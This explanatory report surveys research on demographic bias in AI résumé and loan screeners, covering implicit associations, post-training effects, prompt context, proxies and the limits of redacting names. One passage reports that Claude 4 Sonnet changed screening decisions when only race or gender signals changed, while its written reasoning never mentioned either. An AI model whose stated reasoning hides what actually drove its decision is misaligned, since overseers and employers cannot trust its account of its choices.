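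$$\frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)}+\frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)}-1$$

The score runs from −1, when every pairing contradicts the stereotype, to 1, when every pairing fits it. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them in science and mathematics. This gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

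Bai and colleagues tested eight models with 33,600 prompts and found stereotyped word pairings for 19 of 21 topics. They also asked the models to make decisions. For example, when GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a white candidate and recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job, it tended to choose the white candidate as the executive. The models' decisions were less biased than their word pairings, but still disadvantaged the marginalised group on average.

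The pairings also helped to predict GPT-4's decisions. When the association score was one point higher, the distance between no bias and a complete stereotype, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group were 2.68 times as high. This figure probably overstates the connection. GPT-4 completed both tasks in one prompt, so its word pairings were part of the text from which it produced the decision. Bai and colleagues also matched the content of the two tasks, which they acknowledge makes the decisions less realistic.

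GPT-4 was also less biased when it gave a yes-or-no judgment on one person than when it assigned two people to two roles. An audit of individual yes-or-no decisions may therefore understate the bias an employer gets when it asks a model to compare candidates.

All eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't cover newer ones. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on models from 2024 and 2025, using 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in the original test. They ran it with and without *reasoning*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

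| Models | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, the associations were still strong. Reasoning removed about 70% of the bias in the OpenAI and Claude rows and almost none in the other two. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of its drop, but the Claude row compares Claude Opus 4.1 with and without reasoning.

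A second experiment used words that are neutral in meaning but usually appear near positive or negative words, such as "cause", which often precedes words like "damage". Reasoning did not produce a similar drop in these associations, so it does not seem to weaken learned associations in general. More likely, some models recognise a social stereotype and correct for it when given room to reason.

### When a model does not register race

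*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of recognition by comparing two versions of Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. Both had the same pretraining, but only one had gone through post-training. In half of the experiment, the researchers asked the model directly whether it agreed that, say, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the other half, they asked it to do the pairing itself. They matched the wording and length of the two kinds of prompt, 9,232 in all.

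Post-training cut the model's agreement with the stereotyped statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on the pairing task, where 50% would be neutral, it raised the share of stereotyped answers from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model's share fell to 38.5%, meaning it leaned against the stereotype.

Sun and colleagues think that the post-trained model reads "black" and "white" as colours unless the prompt makes race obvious, and that its learned caution about race therefore never comes into play. To check this, they examined *internal representations*, the patterns of numbers that encode concepts inside a model, in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the representation of "black" or "white" from a pairing prompt into a question asking whether a blank stood for race or colour. They then measured how far each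 answer's probability moved:

$$r=\Delta P(\text{colour})-\Delta P(\text{race})$$

A positive $r$ means the model encoded the word more as a colour than as a race. In the post-trained model, $r$ was 0.188 for the ordinary pairing prompts, almost the same as for prompts openly about colours (0.189), and −0.345 for prompts with names. In the base model, all three values were close to zero. When the researchers inserted a representation taken from the phrase "Race: black and white", stereotyped pairings in the post-trained model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports the idea that the missing concept was part of the cause.

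The diagnosis has two weaknesses. First, English has long used black and white as metaphors for bad and good, so a model that treats the words as colours may pair "black" with "guilty" without making any judgment about people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial, a standard not everyone will accept. Second, the evidence about mechanism comes from the 8B model, which agreed with the openly stereotyped statements 61.1% of the time even after post-training, so it was not a model that passed direct tests while its associations stayed hidden.

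For hiring, the result with names matters more than the headline figure because résumés contain names far more often than the word "black". It suggests that a clear indication of race can trigger a correction that an ambiguous one does not. If résumé screening works the same way, deleting the name could remove the correction but leave fainter signals of race in place. This inference extrapolates from word pairings in one model family.

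### Representations of competence

The associations most relevant to hiring concern competence. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for them in three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, all from 2024. They averaged each model's internal representations of sentences that an expert might write, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and did the same for a novice. Subtracting the novice average from the expert one gives a direction, $e$. The competence score of a new text with representation $h$ is how far it extends along that direction:

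$$E=\frac{h\cdot e}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

To confirm that the direction affected behaviour, the researchers added it to the models' representations or subtracted it while the models screened résumés. Gemma-2-2B normally recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates. Adding the direction raised this to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered it to 24.8%. In Llama-3-8B, subtracting the direction lowered the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%.

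Fuentes and Mueller then gave the models 2,000 work-related questions, each followed by a detail about the user, such as "I'm a woman". The scores varied with race, gender and income, but in no consistent direction. Gemma-2-2B scored white and Black users above Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Stating a relevant occupation generally narrowed the gaps.

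The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, but after post-training, the models wrote simpler answers for users who described themselves as low-income. Their base versions had not shown this gap.

The hiring test does not support the idea of a hidden bias, meaning one that is present in a model's representations but not in its output. The test used 111 résumés with names that indicated race and gender, and hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups in any model. In the paper's appendix, the competence scores did not differ significantly either, and in Gemma-2-9B they ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3 across the four combinations of race and gender. The main text nevertheless describes the test as a case where the internal signals differ even though the decisions do not. The evidence for hidden bias therefore comes from the questions in which users stated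 their group outright. The hiring test was also too small to rule out gaps of a few points, because some of its rates have margins of error of about nine points.

### How the findings fit together

The evidence on post-training seems contradictory. In the models that Yahia and colleagues studied, scores on sentence-based bias tests barely changed after pretraining. Yet instruction tuning made hiring decisions much more sensitive to demographics. Gao and colleagues also found that the racial gap reversed direction between OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and some later models.

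These results are compatible if a model can keep its representation of a group and change how it uses it. As a simplification, suppose that a screening model gives each applicant a score

$$s=w_q\,q+w_g\,g$$

where $q$ represents qualifications, $g$ represents the applicant's group, and the weights $w_q$ and $w_g$ depend on the task. Pretraining creates $g$. Post-training can leave it intact but change $w_g$ from 0.1 to −0.1 when the prompt contains a résumé and an instruction to screen it. The preference then reverses, though the model still represents the group as it did before. A sentence test would not detect the change, because it measures how the model uses $g$ when predicting ordinary prose.

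Some direct evidence suggests that the representations behind stereotyped preferences survive post-training. Yahia and colleagues swapped internal states between a base model and its post-trained version, with little effect on those preferences. One post-trained Llama model also leaned towards the stereotype when the prompt said "black" and against it when the prompt gave a name.

The reversal between generations is weaker evidence about post-training than the comparisons within one architecture. Successive commercial models also differ in pretraining text and size, and their developers do not publish the intermediate versions.

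Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their evidence suggests this is true of the associations themselves, although later training can evidently greatly increase or reduce bias in hiring decisions. But if the model still represents group membership, finding no gap between groups on one task gives little assurance that there is none on another.

### Past decisions as training data

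A firm can also train a screening model on its own records, using each past application as an example and the firm's decision as the correct answer, or *label*. The model then learns to predict whom the firm would have hired, which may differ from who would have done the job well.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied in the past, and 50 in each group were qualified. Recruiters hired 40 of the qualified men, 20 of the qualified women, and nobody else. A model that can tell the groups apart and fits these records as closely as possible will give a qualified man an 80% chance of being hired and a qualified woman a 40% chance. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would produce the same estimates.

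The usual check on a model's quality, its accuracy on past decisions, makes the bias worse. If the screener accepts everyone with a chance above 50%, it accepts all the qualified men and rejects all the women. This matches 170 of the 200 past decisions, or 85%. A fair screener that accepted every qualified applicant would match only 160, or 80%. A firm that used accuracy to choose between them would pick the one that discriminates, and that screener would treat women more harshly than the recruiters did.

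In the best-known real case, Amazon developed a résumé screener and then abandoned it, as Reuters reported in 2018. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) describes it as a system that learned from the records of male-dominated recruitment and disadvantaged female applicants. According to Reuters, it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club. The tool predates today's chat models, but a newer model trained on the same records could learn the same pattern because the problem lies in the labels.

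Labels based on performance are better in principle, because they record something closer to what the employer wants. But managers' ratings can contain the same prejudice as hiring decisions, and in the example the firm would have no ratings for the 30 qualified women it rejected.

A system that learns from the results of its own choices can extend gaps between groups. If a few early hires from one group happen to do badly, it may stop choosing people from that group and never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that language models can acquire new biases as they try different choices, so starting with an unbiased model may not be enough.

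Specialised screeners are becoming attractive for their speed and low cost rather than for fairness. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) audited JEV, a "decision model" for recruitment, on 572 English-language CVs and 11 job descriptions. JEV predicted about as well as leading generative models, gave more consistent answers, and was up to 33 times as fast and 67 times cheaper. Small demographic biases remained, particularly when names indicated the group. Finding such biases in a finished screener does not establish whether they came from the labels or from earlier training.

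### Company details in the prompt

A firm can change a model's bias without training the model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked commercial and open models whether to interview candidates for information technology jobs, changing the names on real résumés to indicate race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, these instructions worked, and gaps between groups stayed below two percentage points in the open models.

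The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, Mistral Small 24B, an open model, selected Black candidates for interview at a rate 11 points higher than white candidates, up from 2 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the settings, average gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

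When the prompt included Meta's text, having the commercial models reason before answering eliminated the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, yet its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks found gaps of similar size after removing all the phrases on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, so those phrases do not seem to explain the direction of the gap. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction. The models may have been overcorrecting in response to the instructions against discrimination, which remained in every version. If so, the company details must somehow strengthen that response, since the same instructions produced almost no gap in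 the simple prompt.

Part of the effect could also be arithmetic, since a preference changes a yes-or-no decision only for candidates near the threshold. Suppose that changing the name always shifts the log-odds of an interview by 0.5. That shift could produce interview rates of 95% for one group and 92% for the other, a gap of 3 points, or rates of 62% and 50%, a gap of 12 points. A culture description or selection rule that makes the model stricter could therefore reveal a preference it already had. In either case, an employer cannot rely on an audit that used a different prompt.

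The direction of these gaps seems to conflict with the experiment in which GPT-4 steered Black candidates towards secretarial work, but the models and the decisions both differ. A screener could invite more Black candidates to interview and still recommend them for the lower-status job when it has two to fill. An audit of interview decisions alone would miss the bias in job recommendations.

The models in the company experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, which most employers would provide. The exact gaps in its results are therefore a poor guide to any current product.

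### Machine-written applications

The choice of model can also affect which applicants' writing is favored. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that language models chose items with machine-written descriptions more often than people did. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested this preference in simulated hiring by pairing human-written résumé summaries with versions that the screening model had written for the same candidates. Candidates with the model's own version were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, on average across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

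This can produce an outcome gap if some groups use the same model as the employer more often, though it is not itself a demographic bias. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B use that model, and that using it raises an applicant's chance of being shortlisted from 20% to 32%, the top of the measured range. The selection rates are then 27.2% and 24.8%, an adverse impact ratio of 0.91. That ratio is above the 0.8 warning level, but the gap would add to any other. Deleting the name would not remove this gap, because it comes from the style of the remaining text.

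## How a removed attribute can still shape a decision

A firm that buys a finished model cannot change how the developer trained it, but it can delete sensitive fields from applications before the model processes them. The argument for doing so is short:

1. A decision cannot depend on something the decider does not see.
2. Bias is a decision's dependence on a protected attribute.
3. Therefore, hiding the attribute ends bias.

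Computer scientists call removing sensitive fields *fairness through unawareness* or *fairness through blindness*. A deleted name cannot produce a counterfactual gap, which is a difference in decisions caused by changing only the name. A firm can remove the fields without measuring anyone's prejudice or deciding how large a gap would be fair, and an outsider can easily check that it has done so. This is also normal practice with older predictive software. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, report that all commonly used predictive algorithms leave out race, and many also leave out correlates of race such as employment and education.

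### Trials of blind recruitment

The best practical support for redaction comes from trials with human recruiters. *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review from the German labour economics institute IZA, reports that blind auditions strongly affected the gender mix of symphony orchestras. It also covers trials of anonymous job applications in several countries. In most of these trials, minority candidates who applied anonymously got interviews as often as comparable majority candidates.

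Effects on actual hiring were less consistent. When part of Gothenburg's local administration in Sweden used anonymous applications from 2004 to 2006, women and migrants both had better chances of an interview, but this led to more job offers only for women. In two Dutch trials, minority and majority candidates got job offers at similar rates whether or not their applications were anonymous.

In a large French trial, by contrast, anonymous résumés made participating firms less likely to interview and hire minority candidates (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015, *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*). About 1,000 firms volunteered, and the public employment service randomly chose which of them would receive anonymous résumés. The researchers give two reasons for the result. Firms that already favoured minority candidates were more likely to volunteer, and anonymity prevented them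 from favouring those candidates. Recruiters may also be more forgiving of a weakness, such as a gap in employment, when they know the candidate comes from a disadvantaged group. At a European research institution, anonymous applications similarly lowered the share of women invited to interview, because they blocked an effort to recruit more women.

IZA concludes that the effect of anonymity depends on whether it replaces discrimination, preferential treatment or equal treatment. The same should be true of language models. With the recent models that slightly favour Black-sounding names, deleting names would tend to result in fewer Black candidates getting interviews.

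### Two kinds of dependence

The argument for redaction relies on an ambiguity in the word "depend". A decision depends *directly* on a sensitive field when the field itself affects the decision, which a paired test can detect. It depends *statistically* on the attribute when members of one group get worse decisions than equally qualified members of another.

Removing an attribute prevents a decision from depending on it directly. But if only direct dependence counts as bias, a bank that refuses to lend in Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, is unbiased as long as it never records anyone's race. Redlining does count as bias if the definition includes statistical dependence, which a decider can produce without seeing the attribute. The first premise therefore holds only if bias means direct dependence, while the second is plausible only if bias also includes statistical dependence.

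Computer scientists have made this objection for well over a decade. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe discrimination through *redundant encoding*, which replaces a test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. They call it a successful attack on blindness, the practice of ignoring the sensitive attribute. Redaction can therefore fail, but how often and by how much depends on what the remaining fields reveal and how the decider uses them.

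### What makes a field a proxy

A field $X$ is a proxy for group membership if some value of it changes the probability that the applicant belongs to group B:

$$P(B\mid X=x)\neq P(B)\quad\text{for some } x$$

The *Bayes factor* measures how strongly a value in a remaining field, such as a home district, signals membership in group B. It is the share of group B with that value divided by the share of group A with it. If 80% of B and 20% of A live in a district, the factor is 4, so an address there multiplies the odds that an applicant belongs to B by 4. When the groups are the same size, the probability rises from 50% to 80%. When B makes up 3% of applicants, it rises only to 11%.

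Sharma (2026) considers a rule for choosing which fields a lender should delete in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. The rule flags a field only if it can make group membership 95% certain. This requires a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half of applicants, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so the smallest groups get the least protection. Sharma, who works for the online lender Upstart, proposes requiring the same factor for every group.

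Nearly everything in an application is a proxy to some degree, so a firm cannot use this definition alone to decide which fields to delete. That decision also depends on why a field is useful.

Some fields help a model make predictions only because they correlate with a protected attribute. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, imagine a life insurer that uses a model to set prices and charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which predict certain cancers. Membership predicts insurance claims because members are more likely to carry the variants. If the model included everyone's genetic results, membership would not improve its predictions. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic information, which the law may forbid the insurer to use. The higher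 price may also fall mostly on Black customers, which would be a disparate impact by race. It would not be what Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination by race, because membership would predict claims just as well if the model included everyone's race.

Some fields predict the outcome in their own right and also correlate with a group. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US employment regulator, describes how the company Evolv predicted which employees would quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and work, which can also correlate with race because American cities are segregated. Evolv dropped the field, but other companies used it. In lending, the length of a credit history helps to predict repayment and also reveals age. Barocas and Selbst, who developed their argument in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), see no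 obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be to be worrying, or how relevant a field must be to justify keeping it.

Finally, several fields can together reveal a person's group even when each reveals little alone. Dwork and colleagues cite a study that predicted whether men were gay from the sexual preferences of their male friends on Facebook. The pattern across many friends is much stronger evidence than any one friend's preference, so deleting a user's own entries for sex and sexual interest would almost certainly not hide his orientation. A reviewer who checks fields one at a time can approve every field in such a profile and miss what they reveal together.

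### Revealing the group and using it

A field can reveal an applicant's group without a model using it for that purpose. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) calls the ability to reveal the group a proxy's capacity, and the model's reliance on that ability its use. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a bank that serves two mostly white zip codes and two mostly Black ones. If the bank lends only in the white zip codes, it is using zip code in place of race. If it lends in one white and one Black zip code, its rule has no connection with race, even though every applicant's zip code still reveals it.

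The bank could also hide its discrimination by using zip codes to pick out white applicants, then also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Offers might no longer correlate with race, so an audit of approval rates would not reveal that race still affects whether people who want a loan get one.

Datta and colleagues look for proxies, which they treat as steps inside the model whose results are closely associated with a demographic group and also affect the decision. They leave people to judge whether a particular use of a proxy is acceptable, since a business may have a good reason for it. Their method requires access to the model's code, and they applied it to models such as decision trees and linear formulas. It can also miss many weak proxies that together have a large influence. Both limits are serious for language models, which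 spread their computation over billions of parameters and process free text full of weak signals.

### How much of a past bias survives

When a firm trains a model on its own past decisions, the effect of removing a sensitive field can be calculated. Suppose recruiters scored applicants on merit but took 10 points off for everyone in group B. Groups A and B are equal in size and merit, but 80% of B and 20% of A live in one district. The firm then fits a model to the old scores, using information about merit and district but not group.

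Among past applicants from the district, 80% belonged to B, so their scores were on average 8 points below their merit. Elsewhere, 20% belonged to B, and the average shortfall was 2 points. Without the group field, the model fits the records best by deducting 8 points from residents of the district and 2 from everyone else. The average deduction is then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{group B:}\quad & 0.8\times 8+0.2\times 2=6.8\\ \text{group A:}\quad & 0.2\times 8+0.8\times 2=3.2\end{aligned}$$

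Redaction has cut the gap from 10 points to 3.6. It has also moved some of the penalty to members of A who live in the district, who now lose 8 points because of a prejudice against B.

Adding proxies restores more of the gap. Suppose a college and a hobby each have the same 80–20 split, and that within each group, none of the three fields helps predict the others.

| Proxies left in the application | Largest deduction | Gap between groups | Applicants whose group the best guess gets right |
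|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 0 | 50% |
| District | 8 points | 3.6 points | 80% |
| District and college | 9.4 points | 5.3 points | 80% |
| District, college and hobby | 9.8 points | 6.6 points | 90% |

Adding the college to the district does not make guesses about the group more accurate, yet it widens the gap from 3.6 to 5.3 points. When the college and district agree, the guess becomes more certain, rising from 80% to 94%, but when they disagree, it is no better than chance. The percentage of correct guesses is therefore a poor guide to how much bias remains.

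The general rule uses a different measure. Let $G$ be 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A, let $\pi$ be B's share of applicants, and let $c$ be the old penalty. Let $p$ be the probability that an applicant belongs to B, given all the remaining fields. The best-fitting model deducts $c\,p$ from each applicant, so the gap is

$$c\,\big(E[p\mid G=1]-E[p\mid G=0]\big)$$

Because $p$ is the average of $G$ among applicants with the same fields, $E[pG]=E[p^2]$. The two averages are therefore

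$$E[p\mid G=1]=\frac{E[p^2]}{\pi},\qquad E[p\mid G=0]=\frac{\pi-E[p^2]}{1-\pi}$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{c}=\frac{E[p^2]-\pi^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}=R^2$$

The share of the gap that remains equals the *R-squared* from predicting group membership with the other fields, which is the proportion of the variation in membership that those fields explain. With only the district, the predicted probability of membership, $p$, is 0.8 for half of applicants and 0.2 for the other half, so its variance is 0.09. Group membership, $G$, has a variance of 0.25, so the share that remains is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36.

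The rule holds only if the old penalty is the same for every member of B, the model has full information about merit, future applicants resemble past ones, and the model has enough data and flexibility to learn how the fields combine. The groups can differ in size. With three proxies, a model that can only add up a separate deduction for each field would keep 6.3 points of the gap instead of 6.6. If merit differed between the groups, the score gap would include that difference as well as the surviving penalty. The rule applies to scores. If the firm turns them into yes-or-no decisions, the gap in selection rates depends on how many applicants are near the cut-off.

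The same arithmetic applies to a preference. If recruiters had added 10 points for members of B, redaction would leave 3.6 of them.

### Whether more data helps

Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination is virtually inevitable when the law bars the use of an attribute that helps to predict the outcome and no permitted data can replace it. Deleting the obvious proxies only leads the software to less obvious ones. Better data can remove the problem. They imagine a model that screens applicants for a job that requires height, without data on their height or sex. It might infer sex from Netflix viewing habits as a rough guide to height, but those habits would no longer be useful if the data included height. Similarly, insurers have less reason to infer carefulness from sex if they record how often a driver brakes suddenly.

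This remedy assumes the model is learning to predict something real. In the recruiters' records, the 10-point penalty does not reflect any difference between applicants, so no measurement of ability can replace it. Adding fields can raise the R-squared but cannot lower it. More information about applicants therefore reduces proxy discrimination in a model trained on accurate measures of performance, but can increase it in a model trained on prejudiced decisions.

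Neither conclusion applies directly to a general-purpose language model. Its developer never trained it to reproduce this firm's scores, so it would not necessarily deduct 8 points for this district. It might ignore the district, favour it, or penalise it more heavily than the recruiters did because of how the place was described in its training text. The R-squared still matters, because no model could produce a gap from the remaining fields if they carried no information about the group. But for a model the firm has not trained, the R-squared does not give the size or direction of the gap. Determining those requires evidence of how the model responds to the remaining fields.

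### Gaps without any inference about the group

A model can also widen an outcome gap without inferring anyone's group. In 2022, Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared traditional and machine-learning models of default on US mortgages and found that the machine-learning models increased disparities in credit terms between and within racial and ethnic groups. According to Aldridge and Krawciw's *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), Fuster's team attributed this mainly to the models' flexibility in finding relationships that simpler models miss, and not to any input resembling race.

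In an invented example, borrowers with low, middle and high incomes default at rates of 10%, 3% and 2%, whatever their group. Of every 100 members of group A, 20 have low incomes, 40 middle and 40 high. For group B, the numbers are 40, 40 and 20. A crude model that combines low and middle incomes estimates a default rate of 6% for both. Its average estimate is 4.4% for A and 5.2% for B, a gap of 0.8 points. A flexible model that separates all three levels estimates 4.0% for A and 5.6% for B, which doubles the gap to 1.6 points.

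Giving the flexible model each applicant's group would not change its estimates, because people with the same income default at the same rate in both groups. Income correlates with group, but the model uses it only to predict default. Neither redacting the group field nor searching for hidden inferences about race can narrow the gap in outcomes between the groups. Whether a lender should narrow it depends on whether unequal outcomes are wrong even when they follow from accurate estimates of risk.

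### The case for using the attribute

Hiding the attribute can also make a model less accurate. Suppose 40 applicants from each of two groups have a short credit history. In group A, 24 of them would repay, compared with 36 in group B, where many are recent immigrants who have avoided debt. The lender approves any category of applicants with a repayment rate of at least 80%. Without the group field, all 80 applicants fall into one category with a 75% repayment rate, so the lender refuses them all, including the 36 reliable borrowers from B. With the field, it would approve all 40 applicants from B but still refuse all 40 from A, including the 24 who would repay, even though their files differ only in the group field.

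In a 2018 study using data on American college students, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues similarly found that including race in predictions of college grades could help a college admit both better-performing students and more Black students. They concluded that a preference for fairness should affect how a college uses a prediction but should not make the prediction less accurate.

Yang and Dobbie propose using data on race to remove its influence. A firm first fits a model with race included, so that other fields don't stand in for it, and then gives everyone the same value for race when making predictions. In the recruiters' example, the fitted model would deduct 10 points for membership in B and nothing for the district. Treating every applicant as a member of the same group would eliminate the whole gap, whereas deleting the field leaves 3.6 points. Yang and Dobbie tested this approach,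 and another that fits the model only to white people, on New York City's pretrial system. Both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms.

Treating every applicant as the same race or sex cleanly removes an old penalty only when that penalty was attached to the group itself. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer that consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions could learn to penalise the college, and that penalty would remain even if the model treated every applicant as white or male. A general-purpose language model is also harder to correct this way because it has no single coefficient for race that a firm can neutralise.

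Dwork and colleagues take a different approach and require a decider to treat similar people similarly. Let $d(x,y)$ measure how much two applicants differ in ways relevant to the task, and let $M(x)$ and $M(y)$ be their probabilities of each outcome. The requirement is

$$D\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\le d(x,y)$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Two applicants of equal merit have a distance of zero, so they must have the same chances wherever they live. The redacted model in the recruiters' example violates this, because it scores them 6 points apart if only one lives in the district. The difficulty is to define relevant similarity, which may require knowing that the same credential means different things in different groups. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that this is one of the hardest parts of their proposal.

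Using the attribute openly creates a legal problem. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone explains that a firm must not consider the attribute if it wants to avoid disparate treatment, but must consider it to avoid disparate impact. Firms can avoid part of this conflict by keeping group data away from the model and using it only for audits, but if they destroy the data, they cannot measure their own outcome gaps.

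### When redaction works

Redaction works best when the bias comes from the deleted field itself and the remaining material reveals little about the person's group. A blind audition comes close to this, since an orchestra can judge how someone plays without learning the player's sex. Redaction would also work well for a language model whose bias comes from the name and not from the rest of the résumé. It also removes the easiest way for a recruiter to discriminate deliberately.

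Redaction can be worthwhile even when proxies remain. In the recruiters' example, it reduces a 10-point gap to 3.6 points with one proxy and to 6.6 with three. Deleting the proxies as well would close the gap, but real proxies often contain useful information. For example, removing every college and former employer to hide race would also remove much of the evidence that an applicant can do the job.

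How much a redacted application reveals also depends on how the firm collects it. IZA notes that maternity leave is a strong sign of an applicant's sex, and that fluency in a foreign language can suggest an immigrant background. In the German trial, blacking out details on finished applications was expensive and prone to error, while a standard form worked efficiently. A form can limit what applicants disclose by asking only for job-related facts, whereas applicants choose what to include in a free-form résumé or cover letter.

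## Whether a redacted application still reveals the applicant's group

*Recoverability* is how accurately a model or a person can guess an applicant's group from a redacted application. Researchers measure it by deleting the sensitive fields, asking for a guess and checking whether it is correct.

### Languages, activities and hobbies

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in Singapore. They collected 100 job descriptions from 20 occupations, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a résumé for each, with a placeholder instead of a name. They then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, with five versions for each combination of two genders and four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian). The Malay cues included speaking Malay, playing in a kompang (drum)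 ensemble and volunteering at a mosque. The gender cues included building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women. Including one copy without the added section, each job had 41 résumés, for a total of 4,100.

The researchers asked language models to name each candidate's gender and ethnicity, and graded the answers with the *F1 score*. For each group, it combines precision, $P$, the share of the model's guesses of that group that are right, with recall, $R$, the share of the group's members that it finds:

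$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Averaged over the groups, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender, where 1 is a perfect score.

Tan and colleagues removed one kind of cue at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the scores for Gemini 3 Flash, a model from late 2025.

| Cues left in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
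| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

A model that assigned everyone the same ethnicity would score 0.10, and guessing gender by coin flip would score about 0.5, so the rest of the résumé revealed almost nothing. The language line alone was enough to identify ethnicity. Identifying gender took several cues, none conclusive alone.

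Deleting the name from these résumés would have hidden little from a human recruiter either. Tan and colleagues showed five résumés each to 32 professionals, recruited through a public-sector organisation in Singapore, and revealed the extra section in steps. Before it appeared, the readers said they could not determine ethnicity in 87.5% of cases. Once they could see everything, that fell to 3.8%, and they never mistook one ethnicity for another. Their final score for gender was 0.96, but they declined to guess in 22.5% of cases, so the score must exclude those cases.

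### Prose without the language line

Languages were always removed last, so every résumé that mentioned a temple or a dance group also listed the candidate's languages. The table therefore can't show whether those mentions would reveal the candidate's group on their own. A firm might conclude from it that it only needs to delete the language line as well.

Chen and Xiao (2026) raised this objection in *Beyond the Name* and tested the other cues separately. They wrote 20 résumés for four professional occupations in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. Every version listed English as the only language. One version of each résumé had no cues, and the others described community work, activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The cues came in three strengths: explicit, tied to a community, and subtle. All versions of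 a résumé were identical up to the passage on community work, activities and interests.

Nine open models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, named the intended background in 75.7% of cases. With explicit cues, all nine were right every time. With subtle cues, the share ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. The lowest figure is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five groups, which is possible because models could also answer "cannot determine". Chen and Xiao report that the models tended to name a group even when the cues were subtle. A wrong guess can also expose an applicant to prejudice against a group they don't belong to.

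A program can delete an application's language line by rule because the line's position and content are predictable. Cues in prose are harder to remove. Suppose an applicant writes that she organised the catering for a Tết festival with 800 guests. "Tết", the Vietnamese new year, suggests her background, while the rest of the sentence is evidence that she can run a large event. To catch the cue, a rule would need a list of every festival, charity, club, dish and place name that suggests a group, in every spelling. Removing the one word may not be enough if the next sentence mentions the temple that hosted the festival. Removing the whole passage works, but it also removes the evidence of her ability.

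### Real résumés

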